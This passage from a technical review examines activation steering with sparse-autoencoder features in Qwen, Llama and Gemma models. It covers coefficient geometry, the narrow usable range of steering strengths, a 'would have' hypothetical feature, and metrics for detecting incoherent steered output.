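| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 35 | ±10 | 0.29 |

The largest coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but relative to the mean norm of the residual stream they differ by a factor of only about two. A coefficient of 10 is a substantial change in Llama but would be less than 1% of the mean norm in Qwen.

Studies also define the coefficient differently. The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations clamped features to multiples of their maximum activation, so their coefficients can't be compared with plain multiples of the decoder vector. The range of −5 to 5 that Anthropic reported as safe in a later evaluation can't be either.

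Steering several features together also changes how far a given coefficient moves the stream. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the unit vectors of three Qwen features and multiplied the sum by one coefficient. The sum had length 1.91, compared with $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for three unit vectors at right angles, because the features overlapped a little. A joint coefficient of 500 therefore moved the stream by about 955, almost as far as a single feature at 1000.

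### The geometry of a push

If the decoder vector is at right angles to the stream, Pythagoras' theorem gives the effect of adding it:

$$\frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)^2}, \qquad \cos(h', h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(c / \lVert h \rVert\right)^2}}$$

The norm ratio measures how much longer the stream becomes, and the cosine measures how far it turns, where 1 means no turn and 0 means a right angle. Both depend only on $c$ divided by the length of the stream.

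The tokens that Qwen generated had a mean norm of about 840. If we push a vector of length 840 by 1000 at right angles, the new length is

$$\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1306$$

The norm ratio is $1306/840 \approx 1.55$ and the cosine is $840/1306 \approx 0.64$, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57 and 0.64 for one feature at a coefficient of −1000. The same calculation works at other strengths.

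| Coefficient | Norm ratio, calculated | Norm ratio, measured | Cosine, calculated | Cosine, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| −1000 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| −1500 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

We can reasonably assume that the feature direction is at a right angle to the residual stream, because +1000 gave 1.58 and 0.65, almost the same as −1000. If the direction pointed partly along the stream, adding it would lengthen the stream more than subtracting it.

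However, the measured values are averages over prompt tokens, whose mean norm was 1577, and at that length the calculation gives a ratio of 1.18, which is too low. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point to the shorter vectors at generated tokens, but those tokens aren't part of the average. More likely, a few prompt tokens have very long vectors. If nine tokens in ten had vectors of length 840 and the tenth had one of length 8,210, the mean norm would be 1577, but the average norm ratio would be 1.50 because most of the vectors would still be short.

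If this is right, the mean norm is a poor guide for choosing a coefficient, and the median would be better. It also means ±1000 was a stronger push for Qwen than the 0.63 in the earlier table suggests, at about 1.2 times the length of the stream at a typical token.

The geometry measures the size of a disturbance but not its effect on the text. Random directions of the same length turn the stream just as far but affect the output differently.

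### How narrow the useful range is

Experimenters tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. They chose a layer 15 feature that was clearly active on texts about the tower and added its decoder vector at a range of strengths, using 50 prompts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the three AxBench criteria, with the tower as the concept.

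At low strengths the model behaved normally and didn't mention the tower. At high strengths it wrote strings like "E E E E". The best setting was in a narrow range between these, at about half the typical length of the stream in that layer. By the formula above, a push of that size lengthens the stream by about 12% and turns it by about 27 degrees.

Even there, the average ratings were only about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Their plain average is about 1.1, while an unsteered model with ratings of 0, 2 and 2 would average 1.3. Choosing the strength by the plain average would therefore mean not steering. The experimenters instead used the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any rating is zero. The curve was noisy even with 50 prompts per setting, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

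The best strength also varied by prompt, and no single coefficient worked well for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. On the first, a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On the second, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum activation didn't transfer to this feature either. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so that range would be about 25 to 50, but almost all output at strengths above 20 was gibberish. The best strength was about twice the maximum activation.

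Clamping the Eiffel Tower feature increased mentions of the tower without lowering the other ratings. AxBench had found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features together across four layers was only marginally better than steering one.

Ronge and colleagues give examples of what happens between "too weak" and "too strong". They steered the only tennis feature in layer 16 and had the model continue "My favorite sport is":

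- Without steering, the model named baseball.
- At a coefficient of 1, it named soccer and went on to basketball, with no mention of tennis.
- At 2, it named tennis, Serena Williams and Roger Federer, before moving on to other sports.

A layer 15 feature labeled "references to the effects of coffee on health" had a similarly uneven effect on completions of "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model named a margarita. At strength 5 it named coffee, and at 6 it named hot tea and mentioned coffee later. At 8 it began with tea again, then broke down into phrases like "coffee grind grind coffee".

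These examples are weak evidence that steering passes through related concepts before reaching the intended one. Each is a single 70-token continuation, sampled with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). A small change in probabilities can switch one sampled word from "baseball" to "soccer", and the rest of the text then follows from that word. Recording the probability of "tennis" at each coefficient would show whether it rises steadily.

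The breakdown at 8 roughly fits the Eiffel Tower result, since half the typical length of the stream at layer 15 is about 7.5. But the tennis feature worked at 2, far below half, probably because "My favorite sport is" already makes tennis a plausible next word, so a small push is enough. If so, the strength needed to change style should also depend on the prompt. A hedging feature may need little strength on a question about next year's house prices and much more on a question about the boiling point of water, so a coefficient tuned on one could fail on the other.

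The usable steering strength also differs between features in the same layer. Ronge and colleagues used negative coefficients to suppress each of the five coffee features in layer 18. At −10, all five outputs were still fluent text about breakfast. At −20, one output was a repeated swear word, while the others still contained sentences. By −30, none of the five outputs made sense.

The sign also matters, because a strength that is safe for suppressing a feature may be too much for strengthening it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the variety of words in steered answers as a percentage of the unsteered level. For Qwen's "self-disclaimer" feature, variety was 94% at −500 but only 46% at +500, although both pushes disturb the stream equally.

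### Steering that fades

Constant steering naturally leads to repetition. A push that makes "might" likely at one token is still applied at the following tokens, even where another "might" wouldn't fit. Xie saw this in mathematical reasoning, where a feature that led Gemma-2-2B to begin its solutions with "Since" produced "Since Since Since" when the coefficient stayed at 600. A constant coefficient of 200 kept some of the accuracy but was still worse than a fading push.

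For the fading version, the strength depends on $t$, the number of tokens generated so far:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $\alpha$ is the starting strength, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how quickly it falls. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the first three tokens get pushes of 400, about 119 and 50, and the ninth gets about 3. After each push, the method also rescales the stream to its original length:

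$$h'' = h' \, \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h' \rVert}$$

Rescaling restores the vector's original length but not its original direction. In the Qwen example, the norm ratio would return to 1, but the cosine would stay at 0.64.

Steering with decaying strength avoided the loops and improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B solved 5.8% of the problems without steering and 16.8% with it. Gemma-2-9B, steered with a different feature, went from 22.3% to 49.1%. The results also depended on the rate of decay. On the larger model, $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ gave worse results than $k = 3$ or $k = 4$.

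Most of this gain seems to come from the opening word. When Xie added "Since" to the prompt without changing the activations, Gemma-2-2B solved 16.4%. Adding "to" gave 48.7% for Gemma-2-9B. These scores differ from the steered ones by less than half a point, and they come from single runs, so they don't show that steering adds anything beyond the cue word.

This is a serious limitation for steering style. A fading push on a hedging feature might produce "It might be" at the start of an answer and leave the remaining sentences as confident as before. Some styles may persist once begun, because the model continues in the style of the text so far, but others need a push throughout. Xie used a constant push with a strength of 200 to try to make the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B write entirely in capital letters. Steering one feature, whose label concerned rules and conditions in user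 agreements, achieved this in 81.6% of answers, compared with 70.1% when the prompt asked for capitals.

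## What steering a hypothetical feature does to the wording

Hypothetical phrasing is harder to count than capital letters, and there is little direct evidence on steering it. Ronge and colleagues steered one feature for hypothetical phrasing in Llama 3.1 8B and printed the results for two prompts. They count the feature among their successes because its activity and its effects both seemed to fit its label.

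### The "would have" feature

The feature is number 12491 in layer 19, labelled "instances of the phrase 'would have' or similar expressions indicating hypothetical or conditional situations". It comes from one of 256 SAEs that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained on the base version of the model for *Llama Scope*.

Ronge and colleagues examined where the feature is active in a short passage about a woman looking back on her choices. It was most active on "have" after "would", and less active for "would be" and "could have". They don't mention any activity on hypotheticals in the passage that lack these phrases, such as "Suppose she'd taken that chance" and "What if the timing had been just a little kinder".

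The steering used the same settings as the tennis example (70 tokens, a temperature of 0.5 and one random seed), plus a frequency penalty of 1.0. Such a penalty usually subtracts 1 from a token's score each time the model writes it, which divides the token's odds by at least 2.7. This makes loops less likely, but it also works against any feature that is supposed to produce "would" repeatedly.

The first prompt was "I am going to". Without steering, the model described a visit to a psychic medium. With steering, it produced "have to take a look at that" and a complaint about editing a 3D model of a wrecked vehicle. The second prompt was "Photosynthesis is characterized by". Both versions began with the same correct sentence about plants turning carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrates. The steered version then added that the carbohydrates "would be useless to us if they were not eventually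 broken down", and that the plant "would have been useless had it not been able", where the sample ends.

Counting the hypothetical markers in the printed samples gives:

| Prompt | Steering | Words | "would" | "if" | Inverted "had" | Markers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am going to | None | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I am going to | Steered | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Photosynthesis | None | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
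| Photosynthesis | Steered | 64 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.8 |

The only hypothetical marker in the steered "I am going to" sample is the "if" in "if you can believe that", a set phrase that states no condition. The topic changed, but the text didn't become hypothetical, and a different seed could easily have changed the topic too. Ronge and colleagues describe the steered outputs as having conditional statements "consistently starting with 'would' and 'would have'", which fits the photosynthesis sample but not this one.

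Even the photosynthesis sample contains less evidence than its five markers suggest, because some markers make others likely. Once the text includes "they would be useless to us", even the unsteered model might well add an "if" clause. "Had it not been able" follows just as naturally from "would have been useless". Steering may have needed to produce only the two uses of "would", and the rest could be ordinary grammar.

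### Which strength, and which method

The main text gives the coefficient as 15, but both tables give 10. The text and tables agree for two other features in the same study, so this may be a mistake. The text may instead describe stronger steering than the tables show, which would explain why its description doesn't match the open-ended sample.

The difference between a coefficient of 10 and one of 15 matters because 15 might be close to the point where output breaks down. The residual stream at layer 19 has a length of about 35 by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurement, or about 19 if the length roughly equals the layer number. A coefficient of 10 would turn the stream by 16 to 28 degrees, and 15 would turn it by 23 to 38 degrees. The best Eiffel Tower setting turned the stream by about 27 degrees, which makes 10 more plausible. But Ronge and colleagues also got readable text by steering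 another feature at 15 in layer 16, so 15 remains possible.

It is unclear whether Ronge and colleagues multiplied the feature's activation or added its vector, but the samples also offer some evidence on this. Neither prompt contains a hypothetical, so the feature was probably inactive on both. If so, multiplication with the same seed should leave the text unchanged until the feature activates on its own.

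The identical first sentence about photosynthesis fits this. But the two versions split after the word "stored", where one continues "in the plant" and the other "as starches", before anything hypothetical has appeared. For "I am going to", the first word is different. Steering by addition explains both cases, because it changes the scores at every token but changes the sampled word only where the shift is large enough.

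Multiplication could still explain the results if the feature is slightly active on "going to", which refers to the future, or on the start-of-text marker. A coefficient of 10 would make that activation eleven times as large. Measuring the feature's activation at each prompt token would show whether it is active on either.

The software also suggests that Ronge and colleagues steered by addition. They used Neuronpedia's tools, and the default method in Neuronpedia's steering guide, *Steering*, is to add the vector multiplied by the strength. The guide's example request has the same seed (16) and temperature (0.5) as the study. Another option multiplies the part of the stream that lies along the vector, so a strength of 0 would remove that part. Ronge and colleagues say a coefficient of 0 changes nothing, so they can't have used that option as the guide describes it.

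### Which facts survive

The photosynthesis samples are short enough to check claim by claim.

| Claim | Unsteered | Steered | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants use solar energy to turn carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrates | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Plants store the carbohydrates | Yes | Yes, "as starches" | Correct, though some plants store mainly sugars |
| The carbohydrates are food for humans and animals | Yes | Only hinted at | Correct |
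| Photosynthesis takes place in chloroplasts, where chlorophyll absorbs light | Yes | No | Correct for plants |
| The carbohydrates would be useless to us unless they became sugars | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| The plant would have been useless without some ability | No | Yes | Unfinished, so impossible to check |

The doubtful claim is partly right. People digest starch into glucose before absorbing it, so starch must become sugar to be useful as ordinary food. But people also use starch to make paper and glue, so "useless" is too strong. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the plant or our digestion breaks down the starch.

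Steering changed the content here without producing a clear error. The model kept its opening sentence as a plain statement, then added new conditional claims rather than restating its facts as hypotheticals. These claims took up space that the unsteered version used for chloroplasts and chlorophyll. With a longer limit, the steered version might have included those facts later.

I think steering for hypotheticals generally changes more than the wording, because the conditionals it adds usually make new claims. A hedge such as "The capital might be Canberra" still names the same city. But "X would be useless without Y" implies that X depends on Y, which may be false.

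### The list and regret features

Ronge and colleagues used the same photosynthesis prompt when steering a layer 16 feature labeled "references to lists and list-making processes". At a coefficient of 15, the model wrote that photosynthesis is characterized by "a list of pigments" in the thylakoid membrane, then listed six of them, lettered (a) to (f).

Steering this feature changed the content much more than steering the "would have" feature did. The model dropped the definition of photosynthesis and switched to a subject it could list, pigments. The list gives carotenoids and xanthophylls as separate items, although xanthophylls are a kind of carotenoid. It also includes chlorophyll c and phycoerythrin, which occur mainly in algae and some bacteria, so it doesn't describe a typical plant.

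The list feature has a milder effect at a coefficient of 5. Given "Let us talk about", the model began with advice on choosing a web design company, with or without steering. Steering changed "some tips" to "a list of tips", and the next paragraph began with "First". The content hardly changed, perhaps because the text was already heading towards a list.

The third feature, in layer 17, is labeled as relating to regret, mourning and sadness. At a coefficient of 10, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight" instead of the unsteered continuation about the day the writer met a partner. A prompt about summer led to complaints about sand and having to take the children to the beach, whereas the unsteered text described happy family trips.

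Neither steered text contains "regret", "grief", "sorrow" or "sadness", the words on which the feature is most active. This is better evidence for an effect on meaning than the "would have" samples, although the beach text sounds more annoyed than sad. The beach text contains a hypothetical "could", while the other regret sample uses "could" for past ability, in "I could not see the rain". A simple word count would treat these uses as the same, and would find as many hypothetical markers in either text as in the "I am going to" sample.

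### Words or meaning

The "would have" feature's activity suggests that it tracks the words more than the meaning. The steering results are consistent with it tracking either one, since making "would" more likely could be enough to produce everything hypothetical in the photosynthesis sample.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in many features that seemed to track reasoning. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not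 activate the feature. No feature met all of their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

They suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty favours fixed phrases. In their simplified model, the penalty reduces each feature's value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. If $\lambda/2$ is 1, a fixed cue with strength 3 keeps a value of 2. But if the rest of the meaning also has strength 3 and is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each direction gets only 0.3, so all of it is set to zero.

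"Would have" is a fixed cue, but people can express a hypothetical in many ways, including "suppose", "imagine" and "what if". Ma and colleagues offer the model to motivate their tests, not to describe how real SAEs train. They also prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, the type Llama Scope is based on.

SAEs trained on chunks of text rather than single tokens may be better at finding meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the cue words from reasoning text, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of backtracking cases, where a writer drops one approach and tries another, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This result suggests that a model can represent a meaning that its token-level features mostly miss, though hypotheticals may behave differently.

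A good way to test whether the "would have" feature responds to the words alone is the sentence "On school days he would have toast at seven", which contains the exact phrase but describes a habit rather than a hypothetical.

### Steering towards impossible events

"Hypothetical" can also describe an event rather than a sentence's grammar. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the final full stop of matched sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors distinguished the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better.

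They then steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with vectors for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. They added five times the vector at every token, which they judged gave better results than three times the vector. For each of 30 unfinished sentences, they took the five most likely next tokens and extended each by four more tokens.

For "Someone fed the child with a", unsteered Gemma's completions were a spoon or a bottle of milk. The vector for impossible events produced "new song" and "video game", and the one for inconceivable events produced "smile". All of these complete a plain past-tense sentence with no "would" or "if". The vectors change what happens in the sentence, so they don't suit anyone who wants hypothetical wording with the facts unchanged.

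Lepori and colleagues measured the effect by surprisal, which is high when the unsteered model would have found a token unlikely:

$$s = -\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A token with probability 0.2 has a surprisal of about 1.6, and one with probability 0.001 has about 6.9. In both models, average surprisal was lowest for unsteered text, higher for text steered toward improbable events, higher still for impossible events, and highest for inconceivable ones. Ordinary sentences about such events show the same order, so successful steering should produce it too.

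Steering can also make text more surprising by damaging it. For "Someone treated the wound using a", the vector for impossible events made Llama produce "Japanese", "French" and "real-life", which are fragments rather than impossible treatments. For "Someone hit the ball with a", the vector for inconceivable events produced "hammer" and "bat", which are both possible. Lepori and colleagues compared the steered text only with unsteered text, so we don't know how much random vectors of the same length would have raised surprisal.

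Low surprisal is also an unreliable sign of success. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that text whose register had actually changed tended to have higher surprisal under the unsteered model, while repetitive text could have low surprisal. A direct count of the intended wording is easier to interpret.

### A replication

The "would have" experiment is small enough to repeat properly. A reader could use 30 prompts that contain no hypotheticals, 15 open-ended ones like "I am going to" and 15 factual ones like "Photosynthesis is characterized by", and run each with ten seeds. The other settings can stay as Ronge and colleagues had them, and a second run could remove the frequency penalty.

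| What to add | Layer | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| "Would have" feature | 19 | 10 and 15 |
| Modal-verb feature | 15 | 8 and 12 |
| Random direction A | 19 | 10 and 15 |
| Random direction B | 19 | 10 and 15 |

Neuronpedia lists two automatic labels for the modal-verb feature (number 27352), one about modal verbs such as "could" and "would" and the other about options and recommendations. Its steering coefficients are lower because residual stream vectors are shorter at layer 15. If this feature adds as many hypotheticals as the "would have" feature, the effect isn't specific to the "would have" feature.

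The random directions show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. They need to be the same length as the feature's vector, and there should be at least two. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen began with five and used 50 for their main comparison.

The first run of these eight settings needs 2,400 requests. Neuronpedia allows 240 an hour, so the run would take ten hours. Each request returns a steered and an unsteered text. Neuronpedia also accepts uploaded vectors, which could include the random directions.

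For each text, count the markers and divide by its length:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of markers}}{\text{number of words}}$$

It's best to count "would" and "would have" separately from other signs of a hypothetical, such as "suppose", "imagine", "what if" and "if". Someone who doesn't know which texts are steered should remove false matches like "he would have toast at seven" and "if you can believe that". If the other signs become more common only in sentences that also contain "would", the feature may just be adding that word. If "suppose" and "imagine" also become more common in sentences without "would", that is evidence that the feature affects meaning.

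Ten continuations of one prompt aren't independent tests, so it makes sense to average the results across the ten seeds for each prompt before comparing settings. This leaves 30 differences between steered and unsteered text. Reporting the open-ended and factual prompts separately is also useful, since the original samples suggest that steering may affect them differently.

For the factual prompts, each text should be split into separate claims, and two people should mark each claim as correct, wrong or impossible to check, again without knowing the setting. They should also record which correct claims from the unsteered text are missing and which new claims are wrong. For a conditional, they need to check whether one part depends on the other as stated. For example, "The carbohydrates would be useless if they were not broken down" is false if anyone can use starch without breaking it down.

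## Testing whether open-ended answers stay coherent

A broken answer like "it would would would" can score very high on a count of hypotheticals or hedges and still make no sense. We can check a factual answer against a reference, but a story or an opinion has no single correct version, so researchers measure whether it stays fluent, varied and on task.

Steering can harm all three because adding a vector can move the residual stream away from the activations the model normally turns into fluent text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the intended effect levels off as steering strength increases, while repetition gets sharply worse.

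### How answers break

The most obvious failure is a loop, such as the "E E E E" from the over-steered Eiffel Tower model. Whole sentences can also loop. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a small model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. In milder cases, the sentences differ but repeat the same few phrases.

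An answer can also drift off task while every sentence stays fluent. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense in two instruction-tuned models. When asked for a random sentence, unsteered Llama wrote that the sun is shining brightly in the sky. Steering towards the present tense produced a sentence about a 25-year-old student. The original sentence was already in the present tense, so steering changed the topic even though the tense didn't need to change.

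Steered answers sometimes keep their format but lose their content. A recipe may keep its title and headings but list invented codes instead of details. Answers can also become much longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for steering towards compassion increased the average answer length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high coefficients.

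### Measures of coherence

Repetition rules are the simplest check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen flag a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row.

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the average for steered texts by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts:

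$$R = \frac{\overline{\text{TTR}}_{\text{steered}}}{\overline{\text{TTR}}_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that steering left the variety of words unchanged. The paper also calls a text "lexically intact" if no five-word sequence occurs twice and its TTR is above 0.60.

The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its TTR is 0.60. Written ten times, it has 100 words but still six different ones, and the TTR falls to 0.06. The sequence "if you are a carrot" occurs ten times, but no word directly follows itself, so the repetition rules don't flag the text.

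Another measure is the average surprisal of the steered text under the unsteered model, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a prompt $q$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{unsteered}}(y_t \mid q,\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$, where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood per token. Nonsense tends to score high, but repetitive text can score low, because after a few copies of a sentence the model can predict almost every next word.

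Macocco and colleagues tested how well such measures track fluency. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on four small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. A larger language model rated the fluency of the answers from 0 to 2, and its ratings matched the researchers' own on 1,004 of 1,188 texts. Across 48 combinations of model and method, average fluency had a rank correlation of 0.81 with TTR and zero with perplexity. Perplexity was misleading because loops scored well and some fluent but unusual sentences scored badly.

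None of their steering methods used SAE features. The high correlation for TTR probably also depends on how many of the bad texts were loops, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage. TTR has other weaknesses:

- It falls as texts get longer, so a comparison needs texts of similar length.
- A hedging feature that puts "might" or "I think" in every sentence would lower it even if the writing were fine.
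- A sampling penalty on repeated words, like the one in the "would have" experiment, can hide the damage.

None of these measures reliably detects drift, so Klerings and colleagues compared the meaning of steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a language model's internal vectors. The average was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 when the model had to repeat a sentence and 0.77 when it had to change a sentence's tense. They always took the most likely token, so the unsteered output was fixed. With random sampling, two unsteered answers to the same prompt would also differ, and their similarity would be the right baseline.

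The table shows what we should expect each measure to do.

| Failure | Repetition rules | TTR | Repeated five-word sequences | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a loop | Flagged | Very low | Many | Often low |
| Recycled phrases | Usually missed | Low | Many | Can be low |
| Fluent drift off task | Missed | Normal | Few | Varies |
| Frame filled with codes | Usually missed | Varies | Varies | High |

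Reading the texts is necessary even with a full set of scores. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that amplifying personas made text less coherent in ways that drops in knowledge and fluency scores didn't predict. A good coherence score can also mean that steering had no effect. The instruction-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested stayed fluent, but most of their answers were indistinguishable from unsteered ones.

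### Two changes of voice

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think we learn too little from steering one feature at one strength. They propose a "steering grid" that compares a single feature, several features together and random directions, each at a range of coefficients.

One part of the grid covers Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature, which gives answers a contemplative voice when strengthened. This part uses eight identity questions, such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 sampled answers per question at each coefficient.

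| Coefficient | Contains a disclaimer | Flagged by repetition rules | $R$ | Lexically intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

With steering at +500, introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. One answer included "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination". Only 12 of the 96 answers were lexically intact, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the others recycled phrases like "I ponder on the nature", but the repetition rules flagged none of the 96 answers.

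The change of voice is therefore real, but on Qwen it appeared mainly in damaged text. A weaker push might produce the contemplative voice with less repetition, but nobody tested strengths between 0 and +500 for this feature.

The comparable change to a collective "we" voice on Gemma-2-2B did much less damage. At −200, the repetition rules flagged none of the 36 answers, 88.9% were lexically intact and $R$ was 0.98. At −400, $R$ fell to 0.36 and no answer was intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say the "we" voice replaces the disclaimer, but most answers at −200 contained both. The 36 answers also came from only three prompts.

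Steered answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also stayed mostly coherent. Strengthening a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities put related vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers about soup, engines and tyres, depending on the prompt. $R$ was 1.09, and 83.3% of these answers were intact.

Without a coherence check, incoherent answers are easy to mistake for a change of style. When a Qwen feature labeled "metaphysical questions" was strengthened to +500, 51.4% of answers contained philosophical words. At +1000, the repetition rules flagged 88.9% of answers, and only 1.4% contained philosophical words. Without the repetition result, that drop could look as if strong steering had reversed the effect.

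Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched for changes of voice in the top 50 Qwen features, using 12,000 texts and a rule fixed in advance. A feature passed if its typical vocabulary became much rarer, the repetition rules flagged under 10% of texts, and NLL stayed below twice its unsteered value.

One feature passed, but its texts were strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", with an average TTR of 0.09. The commas kept words from repeating directly, and the text was so predictable that its NLL was only 1.3 times the unsteered level. The contemplative answers would have failed because their NLL was 6.8 times the unsteered level. A limit on NLL can therefore let repetitive text through and exclude a real change of style.

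A further check covered the ten settings with the largest vocabulary shifts among those that passed a stricter repetition test. Language models judged the texts, and all 20 verdicts were that the output had broken down. The self-disclaimer feature at +500 had the second-largest shift, so it was probably among the ten. The judges were instructed to reject by default, and no humans rated the texts. Still, the result is consistent with the low diversity of strongly steered Qwen text, so we can't tell from the search how common coherent changes of voice are.

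### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features at once, labeled for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. They used three introspective prompts and three practical ones, which asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one feature at −500 left the practical answers readable.

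When they suppressed all three at −500, one recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Some tyre instructions became sequences of codes such as "(CCL)", and the engine answers repeated "high-pressure".

The repetition rules flagged only 4.2% of the 72 texts. NLL detected more of the damage, rising from 0.32 to 1.41. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the unsteered model's token probabilities fell from about 73% to 24%.

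To count the new failure, they wrote a placeholder detector that flags any text with at least two capitalised codes in brackets or one code like "Vc. 100+". It flagged seven of the 72 texts, four of them recipes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to fill an answer with sensible content. If one is suppressed, the other two can compensate. But suppressing all three features together also makes the total push almost twice as large as a push on one feature. The damage might come from the size of the push, or from suppressing any three features.

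### Controls for size and choice of features

They tested both explanations on the same six prompts. To control for the size of the push, they steered with 50 random directions at −1000, which disturb the residual stream about as much as the joint push. To control for the choice of features, they picked five other sets of three features that were active on practical answers but had little connection to the introspective vocabulary. Each set produced a push almost the same size as the original.

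| What they steered | Placeholder text | Flagged by repetition rules | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three features, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 22.8% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The 95% confidence interval is 4.8% to 18.7% for the original three features, 0.11% to 0.54% for random directions, and 0% to 1.1% for the other sets. The gap between the original features and random directions also holds within a single prompt. Four of 12 recipes contained placeholder text with the original features, compared with two of 400 with random directions.

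All seven flagged texts from the joint suppression contained invented codes or placeholder quantities. Of the six flagged texts from random directions, three contained only ordinary brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two repeated themselves in a loop, and one was borderline.

Neither the size of the push nor the number of features explains the placeholder text by itself. On Qwen, the original three features differ from the controls more in the kind of damage they cause than in the amount. Random directions reduced the variety of words about as much as the philosophy feature did alone, and the repetition rules flagged 54.2% of the texts from one of the other feature sets.

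It is less clear that combining the features matters. Steering with the philosophy feature alone, at a similar strength, produced placeholder text in one of 90 answers, and the confidence interval for that rate slightly overlaps with the one for the combined features.

The detector may also favour the original set, because its rules match strings from those texts. Another set could fill a recipe with a different kind of nonsense and score zero. Gemma produced a different kind of nonsense when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened three of its features together, titling a recipe "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". That recipe is as empty as Qwen's, but its title contains no codes.

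I also doubt that the experiment shows what happens when the model lacks these features, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted vectors instead of setting the features to zero. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on practical ones. If its decoder vector has a length near one, steering by −500 goes far beyond removing the feature, especially in a recipe, where it may barely be active. Setting all three features to zero would be a better test.

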